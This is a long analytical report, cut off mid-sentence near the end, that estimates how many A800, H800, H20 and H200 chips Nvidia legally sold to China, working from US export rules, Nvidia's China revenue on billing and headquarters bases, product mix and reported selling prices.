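# Counting Nvidia's A800, H800, H20 and H200 sales to China from revenue and orders

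## The chips, the export rules and what is being counted

Nvidia, a US company, is the largest seller of AI chips. These are graphics processing units (GPUs), which technology companies buy by the thousand to train and run large AI models. Since 2022 the US government has required a licence to export the strongest of them to China. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for Chinese buyers that fell just within the limits, first the A800 and H800 and then the H20, and sold each until the government changed the rules. In 2026 a few approved Chinese companies could buy a stronger chip, the H200, under licence, but Nvidia had stopped those shipments by November 2026. Nvidia has never published how many of any of these chips it sold.

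The export rules are supposed to limit how much computing power China has, and it is hard to judge whether they work without knowing how much went through legally. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (a measure that weights each chip by its arithmetic speed relative to Nvidia's H100), with a range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. Legal purchases from Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD made up roughly 460,000 of that. The rest was Chinese-made chips, smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. ChinaTalk was most confident in the legal figure because the sellers are public companies whose accounts outsiders can check.

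Even this part takes guesswork, because Nvidia doesn't report how many chips it sells in China. Its accounts give only revenue from "China (including Hong Kong)", which covers every product it sells there. In late 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave unit totals of 4 million GPUs of the Hopper generation (the H100 and its relatives) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. But Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, points out that both totals exclude China. The US government has no public tally either. Nvidia designed the China-specific chips so that they wouldn't need an export licence, so there are no licence records to add up for the period when they were on legal sale.

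In this report, a unit is one GPU package, whether Nvidia sold it alone, on a card or in a server with seven others. The count covers only Nvidia's legal sales and excludes smuggled and rented chips, because counting those requires different evidence.

### Four chips and their sales windows

| Chip | Parent chip | What Nvidia cut | Memory | Legal sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | A100 | Link speed | 40 or 80 GB | October 2022 to 23 October 2023 |
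| H800 | H100 | Link speed | 80 GB | Late 2022 to 23 October 2023 |
| H20 | H100/H200 | Arithmetic speed, to about 15% of the parent's | 96 GB | February 2024 to 9 April 2025 |
| H200 | H100, with more memory | Nothing | 141 GB | Only under licence, from 2026 |

Arithmetic speed is the number of calculations one chip can do per second. Link speed is how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips. It matters because developers split the training of a large model across thousands of chips that must constantly share results. The distinction between these two speeds explains most of the table.

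In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China. Converge Digest reported that the requirement also covered future chips, but only those that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and chip-to-chip speed. The general rule of 7 October 2022 kept chip-to-chip speed as one of its tests. Nvidia could therefore keep a chip's full arithmetic speed and escape the rule by slowing its links to other chips, as it did with the A800 and H800. For buyers who could work around the slower links, these chips were close to the A100 and H100 in performance.

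The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security also thought the China-specific chips offered nearly comparable training capability, according to CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. It therefore dropped the link-speed test in October 2023. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced that test with criteria based on a chip's total processing performance, its performance density (performance divided by chip area) and whether the maker designed or marketed it for data centres.

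Total processing performance is roughly trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. A data centre chip needs a full licence for China if it scores 4,800 or above, or if it scores lower but its performance density is high enough. At 2,400 or above, all but the least dense chips need at least an expedited licence. The H20 has 15% of an H100's speed and scores about 2,370. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023), published within weeks of the rule, described how Nvidia had placed the H20 at the limits on both performance and density.

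Buyers wanted the H20 even though it had only 15% of the H100's computing speed, because running a finished model depends heavily on how fast the chip can read its own memory. Nvidia had reduced that memory speed little. Patel and colleagues put the H20 more than 20% ahead of the H100 at running language models. For the H20 in particular, counting units gives quite different results from counting computing power.

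On 17 October 2023 Nvidia (2023) told investors that the A800 and H800 would need licences once the new rule took effect, thirty days after its publication. Six days later the government made the controls on these chips effective immediately, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). From then until the H20 arrived in February 2024, Nvidia had no China-specific chip of this class that it could legally sell.

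The second window closed without notice on 9 April 2025, when the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export to China the H20 or any other chip with the same memory bandwidth or link bandwidth. This time the test targeted the features that had made the H20 attractive. On 14 April the government added that the requirement would apply indefinitely (Nvidia, 2025).

The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, not one of the China-specific chips. Khan, Burga and colleagues (2025) note in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* that the two have the same processor die and processing performance. Every legal H200 sale to China was made under a licence, and the first licences date from February 2026.

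### From order to data centre

Before a chip runs in a Chinese data centre, a customer orders it, Nvidia ships it, Nvidia records the sale as revenue, someone imports it into mainland China, and an operator installs it. Each kind of evidence covers one of these five stages. Much of the disagreement between published counts probably comes from comparing numbers from different stages.

Press reports of bulk orders count chips at the first stage, and orders can fall through. In the autumn of 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that the new export rule could cancel $5 billion of Chinese orders for advanced chips. Fortune (2023), summarising the Journal's story, reported that Nvidia had already completed its orders for 2023 and was pushing to deliver some meant for 2024 before the rule took effect. A total of all the reported orders would have included chips that Nvidia never shipped.

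The second stage is shipment, which market trackers, the research firms that estimate how many chips leave the supply chain, try to measure. Nvidia occasionally gives a direct figure in dollars. Nvidia (2025) reported that in the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025 it sold $4.6 billion of H20 products before the licence requirement and was unable to ship another $2.5 billion. In the same quarter it took an inventory charge, or write-down, for H20 stock and purchase commitments that it no longer expected to sell, which is evidence about the chips that did not ship.

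Nvidia's revenue figures measure the third stage. A company recognises revenue when control of the goods passes to the buyer, and Nvidia's direct buyer is often a server maker or a distributor, not the internet company that will use the chip. A sale can therefore be in the accounts while the chip is still on an assembly line. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report to US regulators for the period to 26 April 2026, also assigns revenue to countries by the location of the customer's headquarters. It notes that the end customer and the shipping destination may be elsewhere, so China revenue is not quite the same as revenue from chips that went to China.

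When nothing blocks the border, revenue and import are only a few weeks apart and the gap hardly affects annual totals, but it mattered a great deal in the autumn of 2026. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia counts Hong Kong as part of China in its accounts, so chips held there can already be China revenue without having reached the mainland.

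Revenue from the same months shows how widely figures from different stages can differ. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. Spread over 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, far below any plausible price for an H200, so the two numbers can't describe the same set of chips. A third number in the same report, about 10,000 H200s obtained by each of several large Chinese internet companies, comes from a later stage still.

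Installation matters most for what China can do with the chips, but it is the stage with the least evidence. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, most of the licensed H200s had to stay in Hong Kong, which cannot power them. Even for chips on the mainland, sales figures don't show how many are running. ChinaTalk's own estimate does not subtract chips that have burnt out with use.

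### The formula and the fiscal calendar

The revenue method rests on one line of arithmetic:

**units = (China revenue × share from the chip) ÷ selling price**

China revenue is the figure in Nvidia's accounts. The share is the fraction of that revenue that came from the chip in question, which analysts normally have to estimate. The share can be zero even when China revenue is large. In the quarter to 26 April 2026, for example, Nvidia booked $4.55 billion from customers headquartered in China but shipped them no Hopper data centre products. The selling price is the average amount Nvidia receives per unit, which can be well below what a Chinese buyer pays a distributor.

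The quarter to 27 April 2025 is an unusually easy case, since Nvidia stated the H20 revenue outright. It now puts China revenue for that quarter at $9.66 billion. The $4.6 billion of H20 sales is about 48% of that. At an assumed price of $12,000 per chip:

($9.66 billion × 0.48) ÷ $12,000 ≈ 385,000 units

If the true price was $10,000, the same revenue means about 460,000 units, a fifth more. An error in the share changes the unit count by the same proportion. For most quarters both the share and the price are estimates, and their errors can cancel out or add up.

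Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January and is named after the year in which it ends. Fiscal 2025 ended on 26 January 2025 and fell almost entirely in 2024, so reading it as calendar 2025 puts most of the H20s in the wrong year. The first quarter of fiscal 2026 ran from roughly February to April 2025. Most fiscal years have 52 weeks, but fiscal 2027 has 53, with the extra week in the last quarter.

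Epoch AI interpolates to convert Nvidia's fiscal quarters to calendar quarters. The simplest way to do this is to assume that sales ran at an even pace through the fiscal quarter and split them in proportion to the number of days in each calendar quarter. The last quarter of fiscal 2025 ran for 91 days, from 28 October 2024 to 26 January 2025, and 65 of those days fell in 2024. If the formula gave 70,000 chips for that quarter, 50,000 would be counted in 2024 and 20,000 in 2025.

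Assuming that sales are spread evenly over a quarter works poorly when a rule change stops shipments partway through. Dividing H20 sales evenly across the quarter to 27 April 2025 would put 30% of them in April, including some after the licence requirement had stopped shipments. Counting only the days up to 9 April would put 12% in April. The total for 2025 is the same either way, but with the first method a chart by calendar quarter would show too many H20 sales in the second quarter.

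The sales windows fit Nvidia's fiscal quarters fairly well. The A800 and H800 window closed on 23 October 2023, six days before a quarter ended, and the H20 went on sale just as fiscal 2025 began. Apart from a few early A800s in October 2022, A800 and H800 revenue should fall in the four quarters from the fourth quarter of fiscal 2023 through the third quarter of fiscal 2024. H20 revenue falls in the five quarters from the first quarter of fiscal 2025 through the first quarter of fiscal 2026.

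## Finding the AI chip revenue inside Nvidia's China figures

China revenue is the only input to the formula that Nvidia publishes, but it comes in two versions that differ by billions of dollars. Until mid-2025, Nvidia assigned each sale to the place where it sent the bill. Since the quarter that ended on 26 October 2025, it has used the location of the customer's headquarters, and it has recalculated ("recast") earlier periods to match. Neither version separates AI chips from the other products Chinese customers buy. An analyst has to choose a version and then subtract the other products, and each step can change the final count by more than a reasonable disagreement about prices would.

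### China revenue since fiscal 2023

| Fiscal year | Approximate period | By billing location | By customer headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Feb 2022 to Jan 2023 | $5.8 billion | – |
| 2024 | Feb 2023 to Jan 2024 | $10.3 billion | $12.3 billion |
| 2025 | Feb 2024 to Jan 2025 | $17.1 billion | $25.0 billion |
| 2026 | Feb 2025 to Jan 2026 | – | $19.7 billion |

The headquarters figures come from Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2026), a note in its annual report that recasts China revenue back to fiscal 2024. Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region*, a compilation of company accounts, lists the billing figures for fiscal 2023 and 2025. Joining the two sets into one series would distort growth. China revenue rose 78% from fiscal 2023 to fiscal 2024 on the billing basis, but comparing the 2023 billing figure with the 2024 headquarters figure gives 113%. The difference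 could be mistaken for a surge in A800 and H800 sales.

By quarter, on the headquarters basis:

| Period ended | China revenue | Share of Nvidia's total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July 2024 (two quarters) | $9.09 billion | 16% |
| 27 October 2024 | $8.14 billion | 23% |
| 26 January 2025 | $7.82 billion | 20% |
| 27 April 2025 | $9.66 billion | 22% |
| 27 July 2025 | $3.99 billion | 9% |
| 26 October 2025 | $2.97 billion | 5% |
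| 25 January 2026 | $3.06 billion | 4% |
| 26 April 2026 | $4.55 billion | 6% |
| 26 July 2026 | $7.88 billion | 8% |

Each of the two January figures is the full year minus the first nine months, and the first row is the nine-month figure minus the October quarter. For the quarter to October 2026, an analyst can skip the China line because the licensed Hopper revenue of $2.4 billion is already known.

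Up to the end of 2025, the China revenue in the table follows the H20's history. It was high while Nvidia could sell the chip, and it fell by more than half in the first full quarter after the licence requirement. The rise in 2026 is harder to interpret. Nvidia had no licensed H200 sales in the April 2026 quarter, yet its China revenue was almost 50% higher than in the quarter before, so revenue from something other than licensed AI chips was growing quickly.

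### Billing location, headquarters and Singapore

Nvidia (2025) explained the change of basis in its report for the October 2025 quarter. It wrote that billing location often reflected where a customer centralised its invoicing, while the products almost always shipped somewhere else. In the extreme case, Singapore, Nvidia billed $23.7 billion in fiscal 2025, which was 18% of its revenue and well above the amount it billed in China.

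It is tempting to treat the Singapore line as Chinese demand in disguise. Nvidia has now published fiscal 2025 on both bases, so it is possible to see roughly where the Singapore money went:

| Fiscal 2025 revenue | By billing location | By headquarters | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3 billion | $77.5 billion | +$16.2 billion |
| China (including Hong Kong) | $17.1 billion | $25.0 billion | +$7.9 billion |
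| Taiwan | $20.6 billion | $23.6 billion | +$3.0 billion |
| Singapore and all other places | $31.6 billion | $4.4 billion | −$27.2 billion |

Singapore no longer has its own line, and everything outside the three named places totaled only $4.4 billion. So customers headquartered outside Singapore accounted for at least $19 billion of the $23.7 billion billed there. These are net changes and don't show how individual invoices were reassigned. Still, China gained $7.9 billion, which would be a third of Singapore billing even if all of it had come from the Singapore line. The United States gained twice as much as China.

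Counting by billing location therefore makes the count too low, because it leaves out Chinese companies that had Nvidia bill an office in Singapore or elsewhere outside China. Adding all of Singapore's revenue to China's would overcorrect by a much larger amount. It would put China revenue for fiscal 2025 at $40.8 billion, when customers headquartered in China spent $25.0 billion.

The headquarters basis has problems too, because it classifies revenue by *direct* customer (Nvidia, 2026), not by who ends up with the chips. If a Taiwanese manufacturer buys H20s, builds them into servers and sells the servers to Tencent, the revenue appears under Taiwan, so a count based on the China line misses those chips.

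The count can also come out too high, because China revenue includes some sales of products that never go to China. A server maker based in China or Hong Kong may buy Nvidia products and sell the finished machines in Europe. Lenovo, which has its head office in Hong Kong and sells computers worldwide, would be an example if Nvidia classes it there. A Chinese internet company may also buy equipment for its own data centre in Malaysia.

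If a Chinese company rents chips in a Malaysian data centre instead of buying them, Nvidia's customer is the company that supplied or owns the data centre. On the headquarters basis, the sale counts as China revenue only if that customer is Chinese. This suits this count, which excludes rented chips, but it makes China revenue a poor measure of how much Nvidia hardware Chinese companies use abroad.

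Nvidia's filings allow a loose upper limit on the China revenue that could be recorded under Taiwan. Nvidia estimated that 76% of its fiscal 2026 data centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan came from end customers in the United States and Europe. Taiwan's total was $42.3 billion. If all of it was data centre revenue, the remaining 24% would be about $10 billion, which covers China, Taiwan itself and everywhere else outside the United States and Europe. Nvidia put the American and European share at 86% for the October 2025 quarter, so the share going elsewhere must have been higher across the other three quarters combined. Taiwanese manufacturers handling some of the H20s sold in early 2025 would explain this, but so would sales to Japan or the Gulf.

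The gap between the two bases can include products other than AI chips. For the quarter to July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported $2.8 billion of sales to customers with a Chinese billing location, while the recast figure is $3.99 billion. No H20 went to China in that quarter, so the extra $1.2 billion or so must have come from other products.

### What else Chinese customers buy

Nvidia groups its sales by market. "Data centre" covers AI chips, the servers Nvidia sells around them, and the networking equipment that connects them. Compute revenue is the part of data centre revenue that comes from GPUs and servers. Outside the data centre, Nvidia sells gaming cards, workstation graphics ("professional visualization"), chips and software for cars, and a small remainder. It does not break down its sales in China in this way, so the worldwide split is the only guide:

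| Worldwide revenue | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | $39.0 billion | $102.2 billion | $162.4 billion |
| Networking | $8.6 billion | $13.0 billion | $31.4 billion |
| Gaming | $10.4 billion | $11.4 billion | $16.0 billion |
| Workstation | $1.6 billion | $1.9 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Automotive | $1.1 billion | $1.7 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Other | $0.3 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.6 billion |
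| Compute as a share of the total | 64% | 78% | 75% |

Gaming cards and a little workstation and automotive business, which analysts often treat as the non-AI part of Nvidia's China revenue, can't account for everything besides the H20 in the April 2025 quarter. After subtracting $4.6 billion of H20 sales, at least $5.06 billion of China revenue remains. Nvidia's worldwide sales of all gaming, workstation, automotive and other non-data-centre products came to $4.95 billion, according to its quarterly revenue table. Even if Chinese customers had bought all of those products, about $100 million would be unexplained. They bought only some of them, so the unexplained amount was larger.

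So a good part of the remainder, probably billions of dollars, must have come from data centre products other than the H20. One obvious candidate is networking, since anyone installing thousands of H20s needs switches and cables to connect them. Other candidates are equipment that Chinese server makers bought and resold abroad, and lower-grade data centre GPUs. Epoch AI, which gives the L40 as the main example of these GPUs, sets their sales to zero in its worldwide model because there is so little information about them. Doing the same in a China count assigns their revenue to the H20 and makes the count too high.

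China revenue also exceeded Nvidia's worldwide non-data-centre revenue in the July 2026 quarter, at $7.88 billion compared with $7.2 billion. Sales of licensed H200s might explain some of that.

Compute revenue also includes software and cloud services, which Epoch AI puts at about $2 billion out of roughly $100 billion in 2024. Failing to subtract them inflates a chip count by a few per cent at most, which is small compared with the other errors here.

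Since the first quarter of fiscal 2027, Nvidia has split data centre revenue by type of customer and combined gaming, workstation and automotive products into a single line called Edge Computing. Analysts who want a compute figure for 2026 have to estimate it from compute's earlier share of data centre revenue. That share was 82% in the January 2026 quarter, but networking had been growing faster, so using it probably overstates compute in later quarters.

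### Nvidia's statements about its data centre sales in China

The most useful figure Nvidia could publish is China's share of data centre revenue, because that would exclude gaming, workstation and automotive products. The best-known figure for this share is Epoch AI's, which is 19% while the A800 and H800 were legal.

If the same percentage held across fiscal 2023, when data centre revenue was $15.0 billion, Chinese customers bought about $2.9 billion of data centre products, half of the $5.8 billion in revenue Nvidia reported for China that year. The other half would be gaming cards and other products, a much larger non-AI share than Nvidia's business today would suggest.

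The 19% covers networking as well as chips, so applying it to compute revenue assumes that Chinese buyers spent the same proportion on networking as everyone else. If they spent a larger proportion, the chip count will be too high. The figure also covers the period before October 2023 and can't be used for the period when the H20 was on sale, because the best chip on offer to China was by then much further behind what other customers could buy.

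For later periods Nvidia has mostly reported on particular products, as it did with H20 sales in the April 2025 quarter. For the next quarter, Nvidia (2025) stated that it had sold no H20s to customers based in China, though it sold about $650 million of them to a customer elsewhere. From that quarter on, a count that treated all H20 revenue as revenue from China would be too high.

Forecasts need more care than statements about past sales. In August 2025, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the H20 could bring in as much as $5 billion the following quarter if geopolitical problems eased, according to Fortune. Nvidia's China revenue from all products that quarter was $2.97 billion.

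A forecast of zero revenue from China is a cautious assumption and shouldn't be counted as zero sales. Nvidia (2026) assumed no data centre compute revenue from China in its outlook for the October 2026 quarter, then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there. It made the same assumption for the quarter ending in January 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia's statement that it had stopped shipping is better evidence for that quarter.

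### Two ways to remove the other products

The first method takes China's share of Nvidia's total revenue and applies it to compute revenue. Written out, that is:

**AI chip revenue = China revenue × (compute revenue ÷ total revenue)**

The method treats Chinese customers as if they bought the same mix of products as the rest of the world. Epoch AI in effect does this too, assigning about 20% of compute revenue to the A800 and H800 up to late 2023, and about 13% to the H20 from February 2024 to April 2025. The 20% is close to the 19% data centre share, and the 13% matches China's share of Nvidia's revenue in 2024 on the billing basis.

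The second method estimates what China revenue would have been without any AI chips, and subtracts it:

**AI chip revenue = China revenue − baseline**

The quarters ending in October 2025 and January 2026 are the natural source for the baseline, because Nvidia sold almost no AI chips to China in either. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its fiscal 2026 annual report, reports only about $60 million in H20 revenue under the licences granted in August 2025. China revenue over those two quarters averaged $3.02 billion a quarter.

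The quarters that ended in April and July 2025 are a good test because the correct answers are known. Compute revenue totaled $68.0 billion over the two quarters, so the figures below use $34 billion for each.

| Method | April 2025 quarter (H20 sales: $4.6 billion) | July 2025 quarter (H20 sales to China: zero) |
|---|---|---|
| China share by headquarters × compute revenue | $7.5 billion | $2.9 billion |
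| China share by billing location × compute revenue | $4.5 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Subtract the average of the two later quarters | $6.6 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Subtract the July 2025 quarter | $5.7 billion | Zero by construction |

On the headquarters basis, the share method overstates AI chip revenue by 62% in the April quarter. Compute was 77% of Nvidia's worldwide revenue, so the method assigns 77% of China revenue to AI chips, when the H20 made up no more than 48%. An overestimate is to be expected, because the export rules kept Chinese customers from buying Nvidia's most expensive data centre products but let them buy most of the rest, so AI chips took a smaller share of their spending. In the July quarter, the method gives $2.9 billion of H20 sales to China when there were none. That is equivalent to about 240,000 chips at $12,000 each.

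The billing version of the April figure uses 13.1%, China's share of Nvidia's billing for all of fiscal 2025, which is close to what Epoch AI does. It comes within about 3% of the true figure because two large errors happen to cancel out. The billing basis leaves out a lot of Chinese customers' spending, and the share method assigns too much of what remains to AI chips. These errors don't cancel when there are no AI chip sales, so in the July quarter, with China's billing share down to 6.0%, the method still produces $2.0 billion. Epoch AI avoids this by ending the H20's share in April 2025, based on the export rules rather than the revenue data.

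Nvidia's current filings show only the headquarters figures. Anyone who updates an older estimate by putting those figures into a method that worked on the billing basis will break the cancellation and get the 62% overshoot, with no sign of the error in the arithmetic.

Subtracting a baseline does somewhat better on the headquarters basis, but it still overestimates chip revenue, by 44% with the later average and 23% with the July quarter, because some other sales fell when H20 sales stopped. China revenue fell by $5.67 billion between the April and July quarters of 2025, about $1.1 billion more than the lost H20 sales. Nvidia's worldwide non-data-centre revenue rose over the same period, so a general slump in gaming cards doesn't explain the gap. Lower sales of networking equipment for H20 clusters might, since customers who could no longer get the chips had less use for the switches. If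 so, a baseline from after the ban includes too little networking revenue, and the method counts the shortfall as chip revenue.

Baselines also go out of date. Subtracting the January 2026 quarter's $3.06 billion from the next quarter's China revenue would suggest $1.5 billion of AI chip revenue, even though the H200 licences had produced none. The problem is worse when a baseline is applied to earlier years. A baseline of $3.02 billion a quarter would account for nearly all of the $12.3 billion of China revenue in fiscal 2024 and leave about $0.3 billion for the A800 and H800, far too little for chips that made up most of a 19% share of data centre sales.

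### What this means for the revenue estimates

The difficult year is fiscal 2025, when the H20 was on sale throughout and Nvidia gave no annual total:

| Method | H20 revenue, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|
| China share by headquarters × compute revenue | $19.6 billion |
| China share by billing location × compute revenue | $13.4 billion |
| Subtract the average of the October 2025 and January 2026 quarters | $13.0 billion |
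| Take 48% of China revenue, as in April 2025 | $11.9 billion |
| Subtract the July 2025 quarter | $9.1 billion |

The $19.6 billion estimate can be set aside, because the same method failed badly on both test quarters. The other estimates run from about $9 billion to $13 billion, and the true figure is unlikely to be much below that range. Using the April 2025 quarter's $5.06 billion of China revenue from other products as the baseline would reduce the year's total to $4.8 billion. But China revenue in the first two quarters of fiscal 2025 totaled only $9.09 billion, less than two such baselines, which would mean negative H20 sales when the chip was new. Chinese customers must have bought less of the other products in early 2024 than they did a year later.

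Adding the $4.6 billion from the April 2025 quarter gives H20 revenue of roughly $14 billion to $18 billion over the sales window. If Taiwanese manufacturers handled many of the H20s, the subtraction and 48% estimates are too low, because the China line never included that revenue. This problem affects the billing estimate less, since that estimate matched known H20 sales in the test quarter regardless of the chips' route. However, it is reliable only if its errors cancelled out in the year before, as they did in that quarter.

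A800 and H800 revenue is harder to estimate because Nvidia never stated it for any quarter, so there is no reported figure to check an estimate against. For fiscal 2024, the share method gives $6.6 billion on the billing basis and $7.9 billion on the headquarters basis. Both figures include the three months after the October 2023 ban, so they count some gaming and workstation revenue from those months as A800 and H800 revenue, although those chips were no longer on sale.

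Subtraction can work for fiscal 2024 if the analyst scales the baseline down in line with Nvidia's non-data-centre revenue. In the two later quarters, China revenue equalled 52% of Nvidia's worldwide non-data-centre revenue. That worldwide revenue was $13.4 billion in fiscal 2024, and using 52% of it as the baseline leaves $5.4 billion for the A800 and H800. The plausible range for the year is about $5 billion to $8 billion. An analyst also has to add the first A800 and H800 sales, from the end of fiscal 2023.

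## Choosing a selling price for each chip

Nvidia doesn't publish a selling price for any of its China-specific chips, so analysts take one from press reports and research firms. These prices come from different points in the supply chain, and using the wrong one can halve the estimated number of chips sold.

Asia Financial's *Nvidia's New AI Chip for China Priced Close to Huawei Alternative*, which drew on Reuters reporting, reports three prices for the H20 in early 2024. Nvidia was charging its Chinese distributors $12,000 to $15,000 per card. Some distributors were advertising the card at 110,000 yuan ($15,320). Distributors also offered a server with eight H20s for 1.4 million yuan, which works out to about $24,400 per chip. The price to distributors is the one to use in the formula because it is the only one of the three that Nvidia itself receives.

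### Server, distributor and street prices

A server's price covers the GPUs, processors, memory, storage, network cards, power supplies and the server maker's profit. Nvidia gets all of that money only when it sells the complete server itself. *AI Server Cost Analysis* (Patel and Wong, 2023) puts the price of Nvidia's own eight-GPU H100 server at around $270,000. Epoch AI reports that Patel and Wong's research firm, SemiAnalysis, estimated the cost of the eight GPUs in such a server at $195,000, which leaves about $75,000 for everything else.

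Subtracting about $75,000 per server is safer than taking 28% off the quote, because the percentage works badly for cheaper chips. Eight H20 cards at the distributors' price of 110,000 yuan come to 880,000 yuan. The server cost 1.4 million yuan, which leaves 520,000 yuan, or about $72,000, for the other parts and the extra profit. That is almost the same as for the H100 server, although the H20 was a much cheaper chip. Taking off 28% would price the H20 at $17,600, more than distributors were asking for the card alone.

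A distributor's price includes its own margin, which is hard to estimate even when Nvidia's price is also known. The advertised price of 110,000 yuan was 28% above the bottom of Nvidia's price range for the H20 but only 2% above the top.

Street prices are the least useful, because resellers keep the increase during a shortage. In June 2023, vendors in Shenzhen's electronics market wanted $20,000 for an A100, double the usual price, Asia Financial reported. That summer, the price of an A800 card rose from about 90,000 yuan to nearly 110,000 in two weeks on rumours of a US ban, according to *Nvidia's A800 Compute GPU Price Jumps 20% on Export Fears* (Tom's Hardware, 2023). Neither report suggests that Nvidia had raised its own price.

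The problem has since got worse. Tom's Hardware reported in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that servers built on the A100, by then five years old, had roughly tripled in price to as much as 600,000 yuan. Nvidia earns nothing when one Chinese company resells an old server to another.

### A800: about $10,000 in bulk

The best evidence for the A800's price is a bulk order. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for $1 billion, as Malay Mail (2023) relayed. Dividing the cost by the number of chips gives the $10,000 price. Both figures are round, and the report didn't break down what the $1 billion covered. But large customers had agreed to pay this amount, which makes it better evidence than an advertised price.

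The street price that month was far higher. Shilov, in *Nvidia's AI GPUs Are Selling for up to $70,000 in China*, reported 120,000 yuan ($16,800) for what was presumably the A800. Using that price instead of the bulk price would lower the chip count by 40%.

Epoch AI uses a single price range of $10,000 to $15,000 for the A100 and A800. The bottom of the range matches the bulk order and press reports of about $10,000 for a standalone A100. The range extends higher partly because Nvidia sold some of these chips inside its own servers. Its A100 server had a list price of $199,000 in 2020, or about $25,000 per GPU, before any bulk discount. For the A800 alone, the lower half of the range looks more likely, since the one large order with both a value and a quantity implies a price at the very bottom.

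### H800: working back from a server quote

The H800 has no comparable bulk order. The main quote is for servers with eight H800s, which Asia Financial reported had sold for around 2 million yuan at launch. Getting from there to a selling price takes four steps:

1. Convert to dollars. Epoch AI's conversion gives about $280,000, which implies 7.14 yuan to the dollar.
2. Remove the distributor's margin. Nobody has published it for this server, so assume 10%: $280,000 ÷ 1.10 ≈ $254,500.
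3. Subtract the rest of the server: $254,500 − $75,000 = $179,500.
4. Divide by eight: $179,500 ÷ 8 ≈ **$22,400 per chip**.

Without the distributor's margin, the estimated price is $25,600. The exchange rate matters less. The yuan was closer to 6.9 to the dollar in early 2023, and using that rate would add about $1,200 per chip. If the quote included China's 13% value-added tax, removing the tax would lower the price by several thousand dollars.

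Nvidia also built some servers itself, and its compute revenue from those includes parts other than GPUs. Epoch AI cites an estimate that such servers brought in 20% of data centre revenue in 2023, so the other parts made up less than 10% of the total. Allowing for the full 10% raises the two results to about $24,900 and $28,400. The quote therefore suggests a selling price between about $22,000 and $28,000.

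Epoch AI's range is higher, at $25,000 to $35,000. It reasons that an H800 server cost about as much as an H100 server, so the chips probably did too. But $35,000 is the price of a whole H800 server divided by eight, with nothing subtracted for the other parts or the distributor's share. That would be right only if Nvidia had sold nearly every H800 in a complete server of its own.

Some evidence supports a price above $25,000. H100s were scarce in 2023, and Epoch AI found no other report of anyone buying them at about $24,000, the price SemiAnalysis estimated. Shilov reports that a US reseller listed a single H800 card at $30,603, although that price includes the reseller's margin. Chinese street prices of 250,000 to 500,000 yuan, or roughly $35,000 to $70,000, are better evidence of the shortage than of Nvidia's revenue.

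### H20: from $12,000–15,000 to $10,000–12,000

The H20 has the best price evidence of the three, because Reuters reported what Nvidia was charging distributors. Later quotes are lower:

| Date | Quote per H20 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | $12,000 to $15,000 | Nvidia's price to distributors, on preliminary orders |
| February 2024 | 110,000 yuan ($15,320) | Price some distributors advertised |
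| May 2024 | About 100,000 yuan ($13,805) | Distributors' selling price |
| July 2024 | $12,000 to $13,000 | Price per chip, seller not stated |
| May 2025 | $10,000 to $12,000 | What the H20 "sold for" before the licence requirement |

The May 2024 figure comes from South China Morning Post's *Nvidia cuts prices on AI chips for China amid heated domestic competition* (2024). The article reported a discount of more than 10% relative to Huawei's rival chip, the Ascend 910B, which cost over 120,000 yuan. The discount was not from Nvidia's earlier price, so taking 10% off the February range would not give the reported price.

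The distributors' price did fall, by about 9% between February and May. Nvidia was receiving about $10,800 per chip if distributors were still adding 28%, or about $13,500 if they were adding only 2%. The article also quoted Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis as saying that the H20 was selling for half the price of an H100. Using his firm's H100 price of $24,000, that is $12,000.

The July figure comes from the Financial Times, via The Irish Times' *Nvidia set to make $12bn from AI chip sales in China* (2024). The article multiplied a forecast of more than one million chips by the price to get more than $12 billion. Later reports repeated a million chips and $12 billion as estimates for 2024. Dividing that revenue by the number of chips gives $12,000 again, but this may just be the price used to calculate the revenue, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence.

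The last figure is from Business Day's *Nvidia to tailor cheaper AI chip for China after US export curbs* (2025), where two sources gave it for comparison with a planned replacement. Epoch AI uses $10,000 to $15,000 for 2024 and $10,000 to $13,000 for 2025. Both ranges extend slightly outside the quotes for Nvidia's own price, which seems sensible because most of the other quotes include someone else's margin.

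### Ranges and geometric means

An average selling price covers customers who negotiated different discounts in different months, and the reports capture only a few of those deals. Analysts therefore carry a low and a high price through the calculation. When they need a single price, Epoch AI's choice is the geometric mean, the square root of the low price times the high price:

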